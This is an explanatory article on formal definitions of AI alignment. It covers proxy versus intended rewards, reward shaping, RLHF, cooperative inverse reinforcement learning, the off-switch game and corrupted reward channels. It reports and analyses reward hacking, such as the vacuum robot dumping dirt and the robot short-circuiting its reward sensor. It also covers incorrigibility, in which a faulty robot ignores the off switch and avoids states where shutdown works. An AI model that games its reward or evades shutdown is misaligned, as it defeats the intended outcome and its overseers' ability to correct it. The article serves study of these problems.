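# Defining AI alignment as optimising the reward people intend rather than a proxy

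## Policies, environments and two reward functions

In artificial intelligence, alignment is the problem of getting a system to behave as the people who build or use it intend. Writers use the word loosely, for anything from the honesty of chatbots to the control of machines more capable than people. Some proposals define it precisely using reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical reward. They represent the designers' intentions as one reward function and the training signal as another. A system is aligned to the degree that it earns high reward under the first function.

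Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, expressed the worry behind these two reward functions in 1960, when he warned that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure of the purpose they have given it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes this warning alongside a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and so dumps the dirt out and cleans it up again. The example is simple enough to work through by hand once the parts of the model are defined.

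### The decision process

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, the environment dynamics (the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*), a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

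Running a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions. Its discounted reward is the sum

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

and the policy's return, J(π), is the expected value of that sum. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and gives early rewards more weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps from now counts for about a third of its face value, and a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

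A Markov decision process (MDP) without a reward function describes what can happen but not what anyone wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) starts from such an MDP and attaches different reward functions to it. The intended reward, R, scores behaviour as the designers or users want it scored, while the proxy reward, R̂, is what training optimises. Both share the same states, actions, dynamics and discount, so any difference in how they score a policy comes from the rewards alone. R need not be written down; *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes only that the designer could specify it given enough time, and treats it as uncertain until then.

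There is a second way to compute the return, and most of the theory rests on it. For each state and action, count how often the policy visits that state and takes that action there, with a visit at step *t* counting for γᵗ. The resulting table of discounted counts is the policy's occupancy measure, dπ(s, a). If R(s, a) stands for the average reward of taking *a* in *s*, then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · dπ(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

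The return can be calculated by adding up rewards over time, or by multiplying each situation's reward by its frequency and adding the results. These frequencies form the occupancy measure, which depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. The return is therefore linear in the reward. Doubling the reward doubles every policy's return, and the return under a sum of two rewards is the sum of the two returns. Geometrically, each policy is a point, each reward is a direction, and the return measures how far the point lies in that direction.

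### The vacuum robot

The example comes from the field's standard textbook. In a footnote to its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warned that an agent judged by how much dirt it cleans up might bring in a load of dirt each morning to get a good score. In a later edition of the chapter, the agent dumps its dirt back on the floor, and the suggested remedy is to reward a clean floor instead.

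For example, suppose a robot works in one room that is either dirty or clean and starts dirty. When the floor is dirty, the robot can suck up the dirt or wait. When the floor is clean, it can wait or dump the dirt back out. Every action always succeeds, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The proxy reward is 1 for each pickup, and the intended reward is 1 for each step that ends with a clean floor.

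| Policy | Pickups (discounted) | Dumps (discounted) | Waits on a clean floor (discounted) | Proxy return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then stop | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Dump and re-clean every other step | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Never clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot that cleans once and stops makes one pickup, and the floor is clean at the end of every step. The robot that dumps and re-cleans makes a pickup on steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. The floor is clean at the end of only those steps, so this robot gets the same total under both rewards. The two rewards therefore rank the robots in opposite orders, with the dumping robot ahead under the proxy.

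A policy's regret is the highest possible intended return minus its own intended return. No policy can get an intended return above 10 here, so the dumping robot's regret is about 4.74, even though no policy scores higher on the proxy.

Never cleaning gives the lowest return under both rewards. A robot that starts by doing nothing and learns to pick up dirt improves by both measures, and the two returns move in opposite directions only once it learns to dump dirt. If a robot always cleans a dirty floor and dumps on a clean one with some probability, each extra pickup requires a dump one step earlier, and the step with the dump ends on a dirty floor. For all such robots, the intended return equals 10 − (proxy return − 1)/0.9, so each further point of proxy return lowers the intended return by about 1.11 points.

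Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. In reinforcement learning it is usually called reward hacking, where the proxy return is high but the intended return is poor. In the best-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course. Whether an intended return of 5.26 out of a possible 10 counts as poor depends on what it is compared with, and the formal proposals use different standards.

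### Four readings of "aligned"

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) framed the alignment problem as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". They counted any policy that produces such behaviour as a solution, and credited the first formal treatment of the problem to a 2011 paper by Dewey. They considered only one agent and one user, setting aside whose intentions should count and how to combine those of different people. They did not specify how closely behaviour must accord with the user's intentions, and at least four answers are in use.

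The strictest requirement is that the policy be optimal under R, with zero regret. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call this exact value alignment. The robot need not share the human's reward function to achieve it, because many reward functions have the same optimal policies. A robot that optimises a reward R′ is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. The condition has to cover every such policy because a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies optimal, including the right ones, so a robot that optimises it could do anything.

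Few real systems are optimal at anything, so Brown and colleagues also define a tolerance. A policy π is ε-value aligned if, in every state *s*,

V*(s) − Vπ(s) ≤ ε,

where Vπ(s) is the intended return the policy collects when it starts from *s*, and V*(s) is the most that any policy could collect from there. The condition covers all states, and this makes it more demanding than a limit on regret. Suppose the floor starts clean and the robot does nothing, ever. Its regret is zero. Put the same robot in a dirty room and it earns 0 where 10 was available, so it is not ε-value aligned for any ε below 10. The demand suits the purpose of the paper, which is to design a kind of driver's test: a short set of questions or trials that would reveal whether a robot is aligned. One awkwardness is that ε comes in units of reward. Multiply R by 100 and nothing about the human's preferences between policies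 changes, but a policy that was within 1 of optimal is now within 100.

On a third reading, which applies to the training signal, a proxy is aligned if it ranks policies as R does, so that one policy has a higher proxy return than another exactly when it has a higher intended return. Skalse and colleagues call two such rewards equivalent. They also define a looser relation, unhackability, which rules out only cases where the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Equivalence is attractive because any change to the policy that raises the proxy return also raises the intended return, whatever path training takes. But it does not guarantee anything about the final policy. A weak learner may stop far from the optimum, and a policy trained on a perfect reward may still pursue something else in new situations, a problem known as inner alignment.

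Under the last reading, the policy only has to do better than some reference. Marklund and colleagues object that results stated relative to the optimum cannot separate helpful systems from harmful ones, since a suboptimal agent may still be well worth having. One of their reference points is the baseline value, which is the intended return if nobody deploys an agent. For the vacuum robot, the result of this comparison depends on the starting state. If the room starts dirty and would otherwise stay dirty, the baseline is 0, so the dumping robot is beneficial with a return of 5.26. If the room starts clean and would otherwise stay clean, the baseline is 10, so the robot is harmful because it begins by dumping and collects only about 4.74. Other work uses a base policy as the reference, such as ordinary human behaviour or a model before reinforcement learning.

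### Changes to a reward that leave the ranking alone

Two reward functions can assign different rewards and still rank policies in the same order. If only the ranking matters, comparing the functions entry by entry is misleading, and it helps to know exactly which differences leave the ranking unchanged.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change how policies rank, because it multiplies every return by that number. Adding a constant *k* to the reward on every step doesn't change the ranking either if the process runs for ever, because it adds *k*/(1 − γ) to every return. But it can change the ranking if episodes end and the policy affects how soon, because a positive *k* rewards the agent for prolonging the episode.

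The third kind of change comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Done carelessly, it backfires. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, recounts the case of a simulated bicycle rider that earned reward for moving towards its goal and paid no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and set

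R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it leaves. Along a trajectory, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, so the terms cancel until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, the expected potential of that state, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. When episodes end, terminal states must have potential zero, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out. Adding a constant k to every reward is equivalent to giving every state a potential of −k/(1 − γ), which breaks that rule, so adding a constant is safe only when episodes never end.

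Shaping the vacuum robot's intended reward shows what the proxy left out. Suppose the clean floor has a potential of 10 and the dirty floor has a potential of 0. A pickup then earns 1 + 9 − 0 = 10, and a dump earns 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. Waiting earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 on a clean floor and also 0 on a dirty one. Dividing these rewards by ten gives the original proxy plus a penalty of 1 for each dump. With that penalty, the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the intended reward does.

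The size of the penalty for dumping matters. Lecturers at the University of Washington raise the idea of a large one when teaching the same example. Any penalty above 0.9 makes cleaning once and stopping the optimal policy, because a dump then loses more reward than the next pickup gains. But a penalty of 2 lowers the dumping robot's return to about −4.21, below the 0 of a robot that never cleans, even though the intended reward ranks the dumping robot well above the idle one. This misranking doesn't matter if training finds the optimal policy, but if training stalls earlier, it may settle on a robot that does nothing.

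Ng and colleagues also showed that any added reward other than potential shaping can change the optimal policy in some environment. In a single known environment, other additions can also be safe. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that an added term preserves the ranking of policies, whatever the original reward, exactly when all policies are optimal under that term alone. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if one can be turned into the other by a combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping that action's average reward the same. For example, if the robot's suction works nine times in ten, a reward of 1 per success is equivalent to a reward of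 0.9 per attempt.

S′-redistribution also permits any change to the reward for transitions that never happen, so whether two reward functions are equivalent depends on the environment. In the vacuum robot's room, the floor gets dirty only when the robot dumps dirt, so penalising dumping has the same effect as penalising every change from clean to dirty. But if a cat brings in dirt whenever the door is open, and the robot can shut the door, the repaired proxy becomes misspecified. It favours leaving the door open, because the robot can earn reward by picking up the cat's dirt without being penalised, whereas the intended reward favours closing it.

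### Learned rewards and distance from a base policy

For most tasks, nobody can write a reward function as short as the vacuum robot's, so developers train one instead. Leike and colleagues describe learning a reward function from the user's feedback, then using reinforcement learning to train a policy that scores well on it. They assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the common version for language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds the next piece of text. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, r̂, so that the probability of someone preferring answer *y* to answer *z* rises with r̂(y) − r̂(z). This reward model is the proxy for the intended reward, which is whatever the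 comparisons were meant to capture.

The model is fitted only to differences between scores, so the data cannot reveal a constant added to the scores of all answers to one prompt. Like shaping, this constant is harmless because it shifts every policy's return equally, since the policy does not choose its prompts. Errors in how the model scores one answer against another are not harmless, and an optimiser will tend to find them.

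To limit the damage, developers usually penalise the policy for moving far from the base policy, here the model before reinforcement learning. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a base policy π₀ choosing among actions *a*, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The divergence is zero when the trained policy π and the base policy π₀ agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on actions that π₀ rarely takes. If the base policy picks between two answers evenly and the trained policy picks the first 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. With the roles reversed it is about 0.51, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if π ever takes an action that π₀ never takes.

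Training then maximises the proxy return minus β times the divergence, where a larger β keeps the new policy closer to the base policy. Under this objective, multiplying the reward model by a positive constant can now change the trained policy. Multiplying it by ten doesn't change how it ranks policies, but has the same effect on the trained policy as cutting β to a tenth, so the policy moves further from the base to increase the proxy return.

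## A reward that only the human knows

Penalising distance from the base policy limits the damage a wrong proxy can do, but the policy still optimises the proxy. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a formal definition of value alignment without a proxy, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Later writers also call it an assistance game. The robot's objective is the intended reward itself, which it does not know at the start and has to learn from a human while the two act together.

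The name refers to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which an algorithm observes an agent's behaviour, assumes it is roughly optimal, and infers the reward function behind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two faults in aligning a robot by running IRL on a person and giving the robot the inferred reward. The first is that a robot that watched someone's mornings would learn to want coffee for itself, when it should learn that the person wants coffee. Defining the robot's objective as maximising the person's reward solves this. The second is that IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible gives a poor lesson, since a good one would include where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left too long on the heat.

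### The game

A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot, and its ingredients are

⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of world states, Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot, T gives the environment dynamics (which now depend on both actions), and γ is the discount factor. Θ is a set of possible reward parameters. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on which θ in Θ is the true one.

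The game begins by drawing the starting state and θ from the distribution P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action, and receive the same reward. The robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions so far.

A solution is a pair of policies, πᴴ and πᴿ, that maximises the expected discounted sum of R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) over draws from P₀. This expectation is the intended return averaged over the intentions the human might have had. An optimal pair can still earn less than the human would with a robot that knew θ from the start. Alignment on this definition therefore means doing as well as the available information allows, which is a weaker requirement than zero regret.

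Because the human and the robot share the payoff, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, and neither needs a separate bonus. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer designs incentives for an employee with their own wishes. In CIRL, the robot has no wishes of its own, and misalignment comes entirely from what it does not know.

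### Why the robot's belief is enough

Planning for two players with different information is usually far harder than planning for one. CIRL avoids much of this difficulty because θ is the only private information, so a single coordinator who cannot see θ can plan for both players. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for the actual θ, and the coordinator sees which action that was.

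The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden. Each state pairs a world state with a value of θ, giving |S| · |Θ| states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy with the same return, so solving the coordinator's problem solves the game.

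In any POMDP, the past matters only through the probabilities it implies for the hidden state. Here the world state is visible, so all that remains is a probability distribution over θ, the robot's belief *b*. If two histories lead to the same world state and the same belief, they leave the same futures open with the same probabilities, and remembering which one occurred cannot improve the next choice. The robot sees everything the coordinator sees, so it can update the belief itself by Bayes' rule:

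b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, θ).

There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot acts only on the current state and its belief about θ. But to update that belief, the robot needs the human's policy, πᴴ. The proof assumes that the players can agree on their policies before the human sees θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow such a policy. The robot still needs some assumption about how people choose, because behaviour alone does not determine preferences.

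### Paperclips and staples

In their worked example, the human first chooses to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose the human acts as an expert in isolation, maximising only the value of the two items. The human then makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. A robot that sees two staples infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5. With nothing more to learn, it should act on the average value under its belief, θ = 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, so a robot that saw this would make 50 of each.

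Now let the human anticipate these responses. The table gives the combined reward from both moves.

| Human makes | Robot makes | Combined reward | At θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, making one of each earns 0.02 less reward on the human's own move but 4.1 more on the robot's. It is the best choice whenever 51 is at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). The robot's responses remain optimal when the human behaves this way, so neither player has reason to change.

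So even when the robot expects expert choices, the expert's choice is not the best way to teach it. The average gain is small, from 69 to about 69.27, because only 11 per cent of the possible values of θ fall in the middle range. A robot told θ in advance would raise the average to about 69.28, so almost no further gain is possible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a larger effect in a simulated navigation task. A human steered the robot round a grid, and the robot then started from a random cell and acted alone on what it had inferred about the reward. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding cell and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the other cells. Demonstrations chosen to help the robot infer the reward also visited other rewarding areas, and they led to lower regret across 500 randomly drawn reward functions. They worked best when the robot expected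 the human to be fairly but not perfectly rational. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and many different rewards explain the same path if the robot expects perfect behaviour.

### A written reward as evidence

Robot designers usually state what they want by writing a reward function, which the robot takes literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as another human action for the robot to interpret. The designer makes sure that the reward leads to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind, so it is evidence about the intended reward only in respects that mattered in those environments.

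In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer imagines only dirt paths and grass, so the proxy reward covers only those. The robot later encounters lava. Because the proxy has no penalty for lava, a robot that maximises the proxy takes the shortest route, straight through the lava.

The model scores a trajectory ξ by a weighted sum of its features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass cells it crosses. The intended weights are w\*, the written weights are w̃, and M̃ is the environment the designer had in mind. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is

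P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)]),

where the expectation is over the trajectories of a robot that optimises w̃ in M̃. A proxy is likely to the extent that it produces behaviour in M̃ that scores well under the intended reward. The number β expresses how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the intended weights,

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) · exp(β w\* · φ̃) / Z(w\*).

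Here φ̃ is the average feature count that w̃ produces in M̃, and Z(w\*) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written.

No trajectory in M̃ crosses lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z. The intended weight on lava therefore has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading a proxy with no lava penalty does not change the robot's belief about whether the designer minds lava.

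If a robot can learn nothing more about the reward, maximising expected reward over its belief gives the same plan as maximising the average reward function, so its uncertainty alone does not change its route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample weights from the belief and choose the trajectory whose lowest reward across the samples is highest. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the reward, the route across one lava cell takes 4 steps and the detour takes 8, and the sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and +10. On average the lava route scores −4 and the detour −8, so a robot that plans for the average crosses the lava. In the worst case the lava route scores −14 and the detour still scores −8, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

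The worst case also depends on where each feature's zero is set. Adding a constant to a feature can change which option looks safest, even though it leaves the ranking by average reward unchanged. The method therefore has to measure rewards against a reference point, and average behaviour in the training environment worked best in the tests.

They tried this in simulated grids with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava in testing. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements per cell whose distribution depended on the terrain. It still avoided lava more often than a robot that took the proxy literally. The advantage shrank when the proxy relied on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but in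 testing one of them identified lava as a target and the other did not. The cautious robot headed for the cells that both sensors identified as targets.

The same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases. The method's other limits are harder to remove. The inference works only if some weighted sum of the available features is close to the intended reward, and the error model assumes that designers make independent mistakes rather than repeating the same kind of mistake.

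### When the robot's model is wrong

Both proposals depend on the robot's belief including the true reward as a possibility. An off switch gives the clearest example of how much this matters. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a human decide. The action is worth some unknown amount U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. If the human allows the action exactly when U is positive, proposing is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

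Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Proposing the action first has an expected value of 6, because the human blocks it when U is negative. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the expected value of proposing falls to 6 − 10e, so above an error rate of 40 per cent the robot does better to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. If a robot is certain of U, it has no reason to defer to a human who might be mistaken.

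Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this result fails when the robot's uncertainty is of the wrong kind. In Carey's game, a risky action gives a reward of 2 − 52θ and a safe one gives 1. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and each is equally likely. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error flips a sign, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ for the risky action. That exceeds 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says and whatever it learns about θ.

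In the 5 per cent of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the average reward by 2.5. No outcome gives a reward above 2, so the other 95 per cent of cases cannot make up the loss. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that it does better by ignoring the order.

The theorems about deference assume that the robot's belief about the reward is correct, so they do not cover this robot, which is uncertain about θ but certain of a wrong formula. To guard against bad models, Milli and colleagues had proposed that the robot obey for a trial period and keep obeying if it has failed to predict the human's orders. Carey replies that this check can fail if the robot's model treats shutting down and some other action as the same, because the robot's predictions then look perfect while it keeps doing the wrong one.

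Hard-coding obedience to the switch works better. The human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average reward of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the states in which the switch works, the faulty version does so, and the loss returns. Carey wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to avoid, even when the rest of its model is wrong. Carey also thinks such a system could probably be described within CIRL. Carey therefore objects to relying on uncertainty about θ as the only safeguard, but not to using the game to define the problem.

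### The cost of solving the game

At each step, the coordinator chooses among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| combinations of a rule and an action. Even if θ could take only ten values in the paperclip game, there would be 3¹⁰ · 3 = 177,147 combinations.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the exponential factor. The human knows θ, so once the algorithm has fixed the robot's response to each human action, it can calculate the human's best action directly instead of searching over rules, which leaves only |Aᴿ| choices. In a cooking game with three possible recipes, the time to find an exact solution fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds.

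The change also lets the algorithm model a human who makes mistakes, as long as the human is more likely to choose better actions, according to a known rule. In the solutions, a human who wanted a sandwich sometimes did nothing for a turn, because any ingredient might have suggested soup. A robot that interpreted the human's choices as if the human were working alone failed to complete the right recipe up to half the time.

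But these gains depended on the human's cooperation. In simulations where the human chose actions for their effect on the robot, the pair made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time, even if the human was error-prone. When the human acted as if alone, success fell to about 70 per cent for a rational human and 40 per cent for an error-prone one. In a small pilot, Malik and colleagues found some signs that real people do choose actions to teach the robot, though the researchers call this finding very preliminary.

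### Choosing among conventions

Two players who want to communicate may still not settle on the same code. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, describe a human who can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. Matching the button to the object's colour is one equilibrium, but so is always pressing the opposite colour. Each is optimal if both players follow it, so optimality alone does not determine which they should use. Fisac and colleagues expect people to converge on whichever convention seems most natural, which game theorists call a focal point. To interpret the human's choice in the same way, a robot would have to share the human sense of what is natural.

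In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) turn this into a procedure. A human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, starting with two already in place. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A human who wants the first shape places a block at the side. A robot that assumes the human is working alone expects someone building the second shape to do the same half the time. If it initially gave the first shape probability *b*, its new probability for that shape is at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it takes the human to be. Starting from 0.2, this rises to at most 0.33, and the robot builds the second shape whatever the human's first move.

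Their robot reasons one level further. It assumes the human expects a robot that interprets each move as if the human were working alone. A human who wanted the second shape would then place a block on top, because that leaves no doubt about the goal. A block at the side must therefore mean the first shape, so the robot becomes certain after one move, whatever its starting belief. Both players derive the same code because they share a focal point, which is how the human would act alone.

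Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning solves the game exactly when every goal has its own signal that the human can send without losing reward. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The paperclip game does not meet this condition, because three human actions cannot distinguish a continuum of values of θ.

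Critics had worried that a robot that expects signals would do badly with people who don't send them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least responds more readily to what the human does, which gives the human more control. Their own example supports this worry, because someone who wants the second shape but ignores the robot will place a block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build the first shape. They also tested the robot only in this block game.

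### Assistance games at scale

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with at most about twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten block types. Only the player can see the plan of the house, which serves as θ. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

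A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. An assistant that does not yet understand the plan mostly places blocks wrongly, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for correct placement. They warn that this reward no longer matches the game and might be dangerous, because an assistant could gain reward by stopping the player from building.

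Their own algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the house plan and the player's next action from the history so far. A search procedure then uses those predictions to simulate sequences of moves and pick the assistant's action. With a simulated player, this assistant built about 27 per cent of the house and cut the player's actions from 200 to 158, while the best PPO version built 7 per cent.

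The assistant also needed a good model of the player. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models. Models that assumed near-optimal play predicted people badly and produced the least helpful assistants. The best assistants came from models that imitated the recordings and planned ahead. These results support the worry about wrong human models and show that a modest amount of data can reduce the problem, at least for a task this narrow.

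Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the new assistant 3.1 on average, a skilled human assistant 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate human helpers 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. When a player removed a misplaced block, the new assistant often removed the other misplaced blocks like it.

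These results show that a large assistance game can be solved, but they are weaker evidence that solving one aligns a system. The researchers drew every plan from a dataset of houses and could score progress exactly during training, so they always knew the intended reward. They argue that assistance games remove RLHF's incentive to deceive people, but they did not compare their assistant with one trained by RLHF, which they judged hard to apply to the task.

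For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating chat messages as actions and written task descriptions as θ. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have reason to ask questions, and little to gain from merely convincing the user that it had succeeded. But the judge's score would be a proxy, and the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's errors.

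Researchers have begun to apply the idea to conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which θ is a user's intent, expressed in ordinary language, and either side can end the exchange. The assistant plans with a model of the user that deliberately differs from the simulated user in the tests, so it cannot succeed simply by having the right πᴴ. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with simulated users to train an assistant for image generation. The assistant learns to ask for the information whose absence would hurt the user most. In a study, real participants matched reference images significantly better with this assistant and answered significantly fewer questions.

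## A training signal that can be corrupted

In an assistance game, the robot sees every human action correctly, but real evidence about what people want passes through sensors, software and other people, any of which can fail. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) asks whether an agent can still learn to do what its designers want when some of the rewards it observes are wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward.

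### The corrupt reward process

A corrupt reward MDP consists of

⟨S, A, 𝓡, T, R, C⟩.

S, A and T are the states, actions and environment dynamics. 𝓡 is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, and R(s) is the intended reward of state *s*. The corruption function C takes a state and its intended reward and returns the reward that the agent observes there:

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s)).

C returns R(s) unchanged where the sensor works, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the intended reward. The agent observes only the states and the observed rewards. A software bug, a badly written score and a hijacked sensor are all represented in the same way in this model.

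Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which they calculate from the undiscounted total of intended reward over *t* steps. The agent does not know which process it is in, so they judge the policy by its largest regret across a class of processes.

Regret measures performance, so an agent with the right goal scores badly if it plans badly. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, propose a measure of the goal alone. They rescale the designer's utility and the agent's utility to mean 0 and variance 1, then define misalignment as the expected absolute difference between the two over the histories that the agent's policy produces. An agent with exactly the designer's utility function has zero misalignment, however badly it plans.

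### Why no learner can succeed without assumptions

Suppose the house robot can stay in the kitchen and bake or stay in the shower. It observes a reward of 1 in both places, but one of the readings is wrong.

| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1 | 1 |
| Intended reward in world A | 1 | 0 |
| Intended reward in world B | 0 | 1 |

The robot observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, whatever learning algorithm it uses. If it spends a fraction *p* of its time in the shower, its regret per step is *p* in world A and 1 − *p* in world B. The larger of these is at least 0.5. The worst policy has a regret of 1, so no policy can guarantee a regret below half that of the worst.

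Everitt and colleagues prove that the same limit holds whenever the class contains every intended reward and every corruption function, a result they call a no-free-lunch theorem. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which the intended reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function is C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The two changes cancel, so the observed rewards are the same in both worlds. A policy that earns an intended reward of G over *t* steps in the original therefore earns *t* − G in the mirror image.

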